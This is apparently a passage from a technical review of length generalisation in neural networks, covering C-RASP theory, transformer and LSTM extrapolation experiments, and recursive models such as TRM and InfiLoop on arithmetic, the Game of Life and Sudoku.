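| Task | Zhou and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without repeats | Extends | Guaranteed to extend |
| Copying with repeats | Unlikely to extend | No Limit Transformer |
| Addition, ordinary format | Unlikely to extend | No Limit Transformer |
| Parity, answer only | Unlikely to extend | No C-RASP program |

The argument for copying and addition depends on how much information can pass from the first half of an input to the second. In a suitable Limit Transformer, this amount grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying 1,000 random bits requires passing all 1,000, while the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. Whatever constant multiplies the logarithm, a long enough string exceeds the limit. Parity needs very little information to pass, but it requires testing whether a count is odd, which C-RASP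 can't do in general, although it can compare two counts.

The theorem assumes perfect answers on every input up to length *n*/2 and does not account for how gradient descent works. It also doesn't give the length at which extension begins. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a proof that no method can compute this length for C-RASP in general, and derives exponentially better bounds for two restricted versions of the language.

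### How well the predictions hold

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Among 17 finite-state tasks, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs only on the 13 tasks with programs. They failed even on the very simple task of remembering whether the last symbol other than "e" was a "b". Huang and colleagues chose each network's settings by its accuracy on inputs of up to 100 symbols, so these results reflect favourable conditions.

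*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides, for any finite-state task, whether a C-RASP program exists. The procedure distinguishes even between similar tasks, such as recognising strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and recognising strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers trained on up to 50 symbols performed very differently on these two tasks at lengths up to 150, which earlier classifications couldn't explain. Across a broad set of tasks, the existence of a C-RASP program predicted success better than those classifications did. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also describes C-RASP as highly predictive, for networks with learned positions or none.

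### Fifteen tasks, up to 500 symbols

Transformers look worse in another comparison. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) trained networks on inputs of length 1 to 40 and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. The fifteen tasks included parity, reversing a string, binary addition and sorting. A run "fitted" if it got at least 99% of output symbols right at lengths 31 to 40, and "extrapolated" if it averaged at least 99% on the longer inputs.

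Of 90 transformer runs, 19 fitted the training lengths and none extrapolated to longer inputs. Of 45 runs with LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state, 19 fitted and 12 extrapolated, all on tasks that a finite-state machine can solve. On parity, every LSTM run extrapolated, while no transformer run fitted the training lengths.

The transformers had five layers and vectors of 64 numbers. They trained for 12,000 updates with 32 examples each, and each run could restart up to twice. Half had no information about position, and the other half had rotary positions, which make attention depend on the distance between symbols. Of the 19 runs that fitted, 17 had rotary positions. Huang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover rotary positions, so the comparison hardly tests it.

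Other position encodings can do much better. He and Wu quote the best published transformer results over eleven encodings, some of which give short training examples random positions between 1 and 2,048, so that high positions have already appeared in training. The best results are 100% on sorting, comparing the first and last symbols, and finding a missing symbol in a repeated string, three tasks on which He and Wu's rotary networks averaged between 28% and 52%. The best result on parity was 52.6%, close to chance. The zero out of 19 is therefore specific to these networks and this training, though parity seems hard for transformers more generally.

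One transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly had fallen to chance accuracy by length 50. Unfamiliar distances alone can't easily explain this drop. In this format, the *j*th answer symbol comes 2*j* − 1 places after the input symbol it must repeat, so the first 40 of the 50 answer symbols involve distances that also occurred in training.

He and Wu could detect a harmful use of position using only short inputs. They used a different network, with an external memory, and gave it the number of the current step. They then shifted that number by up to 460. On modular arithmetic, the shift changed 33% to 55% of answers to short inputs, and the same runs scored only 29% to 67% at length 500. On reversal, duplication and stack operations, it changed at most 0.05% of answers and every run was perfect at length 500, so a network can learn to ignore a position signal it receives.

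Without the step number, this network extrapolated in 27 of the 30 runs that fitted the training data. After training on strings of at most five symbols and then being given a larger memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols. Its memory was built to work the same way at every position, so this doesn't show that ordinary networks can learn such a procedure. Even this design needed training examples with enough variety in length. After training on binary additions of up to ten symbols, it solved additions of that length but got no sum of two 100-bit numbers right. After training on additions of up to 20 symbols, it got at least 99.2% of the 100-bit sums right.

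### Recursive networks beyond their training range

Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested recursive networks outside their training range on two tasks. In one, their arithmetic task, the network fills in the missing operators in an expression with three to eight numbers. Given 2, 3, 4 and the result 20, for example, it can add 2 and 3 and then multiply by 4. Eight numbers allow 4<sup>7</sup>, or 16,384, combinations of operators. The test expressions use sets of numbers that never occurred together in training, and the out-of-distribution ones also have larger results.

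In the Game of Life task, the network receives a starting pattern on a grid of up to 17×17 cells and a number of steps, and has to give the final pattern. The out-of-distribution tests use unseen patterns, or ask for 1, 2, 3 or 10 steps more than training covered for a familiar pattern. The table gives exact-match accuracy inside and outside the training range:

| Network | Arithmetic, inside | Arithmetic, outside | Life, inside | Life, outside |
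|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recursive control | 78.5% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| HRM | 92.0% | 13.8% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| TRM | 98.8% | 36.2% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 95.6% | 28.5% | 55.4% | 55.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network | 96.3% | 71.2% | 66.1% | 65.8% |

TRM was the most accurate of these networks on arithmetic problems whose results fell within the training range, but it lost almost two thirds of its accuracy when the results were larger. Much of what it had learned was evidently tied to that range. The expressions don't get longer, so this tests larger values, not longer inputs.

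The Game of Life is closer to a test of length, because each extra step requires applying the rule again. The last two networks did almost equally well inside and outside their range. But the outside score averages over unseen patterns and extra steps, so it could partly hide a large drop at ten extra steps. TRM's equal scores mean little, because it had barely learned the task.

The score on larger arithmetic results depends on which network calls the gradient passes through, as well as how many. Two versions of the new network with the same number of calls scored 71.2% and 17.9%. In the Game of Life, computing each update from four smaller batches instead of one large batch with the same total number of examples lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from 63.2% to 37.7%.

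### More steps on the same Sudokus

A trained recursive network can also run for longer on puzzles of the usual size. Glass and colleagues did this with STRM, their single-state successor to TRM, without changing its weights. During training, STRM had run for at most 16 segments per puzzle.

| Segments at test time | New Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

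In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, TRM also solved more Sudokus when run for 512 segments instead of 16. The share solved at some point during the run rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version with fixed mixing. The attention version solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had left unsolved after 16 segments, half of those 283 by segment 62. It temporarily lost some solutions but had recovered them all by the end, so its final accuracy was also 87.5%.

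After TRM reaches a solution, its state usually settles, but only in some directions. At segment 512, a small disturbance along the direction the state was already moving typically shrank to about 30% of its size or less in one segment, whereas one in the most sensitive direction would have grown about 27-fold. Even those disturbances died out within 16 segments in the attention version, but they lasted longer in the fixed mixing version.

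In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) found that running a network for longer can also make it lose solutions it had already found. In one experiment, the accuracy of a TRM with attention peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Of the puzzles that both TRM and their own network had solved, TRM had lost its solutions to 19.7% after 36 more updates.

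This conflicts with the 512-segment experiment, where solutions were almost permanent. The two experiments used different trained networks, and Li and colleagues ran 26 layers for each update of the answer instead of TRM's usual 14, so the arrangement of the steps may matter. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues retrained a TRM with the published recipe, and it reached 83.65% after 24,960 layers. More computation doesn't reliably help or harm TRM.

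Their own network, InfiLoop, limits the damage by learning how far to move towards each new state:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here *h* is the state the network carries forward, *z<sub>t</sub>* is the newly computed state, and γ<sub>t</sub> is a number between 0 and 1. STRM uses fixed rates in place of γ<sub>t</sub>, but InfiLoop computes γ<sub>t</sub> from the new state. In InfiLoop, γ<sub>t</sub> averaged about 0.40 before a solution, rose to 0.91 at the update that solved the puzzle, and then fell to about 0.56. InfiLoop kept every solution through the 36 updates that followed.

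On a fixed sample of test puzzles, InfiLoop solved 90.9% after 1,872 layers, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.7% after 24,960. The last 21,000 layers therefore added only about 0.3 points. (Its headline score of 97.9% comes from a different test procedure.)

### Longer running and larger puzzles

These gains show that the networks didn't learn a routine that works only for 16 segments. But the extra steps involve the same 81 cells, nine digits and constraints as in training, so a network could have learned each cell's role separately and still benefit from running longer.

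Extra steps also give a search more chances to find the solution. Suppose a network has a 0.5% chance of reaching the solution in each segment and keeps it once found. In 496 additional segments, it would solve about 92% of the puzzles it had failed at first, even though its procedure would be no more general than before. The chance varies between real puzzles, but this resembles the way TRM stays on wrong grids for many segments and then suddenly finds the answer.

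A larger puzzle tests whether the procedure applies to cells and relationships that were absent from training. A 16×16 Sudoku has 256 cells, 16 symbols and larger boxes, and may require longer chains of deductions. Running the network for longer on 9×9 grids doesn't test these things. After training on 9×9 puzzles, the digit-symmetric network solved most 4×4 puzzles but no 16×16 ones. Solving the 16×16 puzzles would have been much stronger evidence of a general procedure, but failing to solve them doesn't show that the network lacks the rule for 9×9 grids.

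In parity and the Game of Life, another symbol or step can change the right answer, so the network has to apply the rule correctly again, whereas a Sudoku's solution stays the same however long the network runs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the network for longer on longer inputs, repeating one short RASP-L-like step as many times as the input requires. On tasks such as copying, parity and addition, this generalised to longer inputs better than the methods it was compared with.
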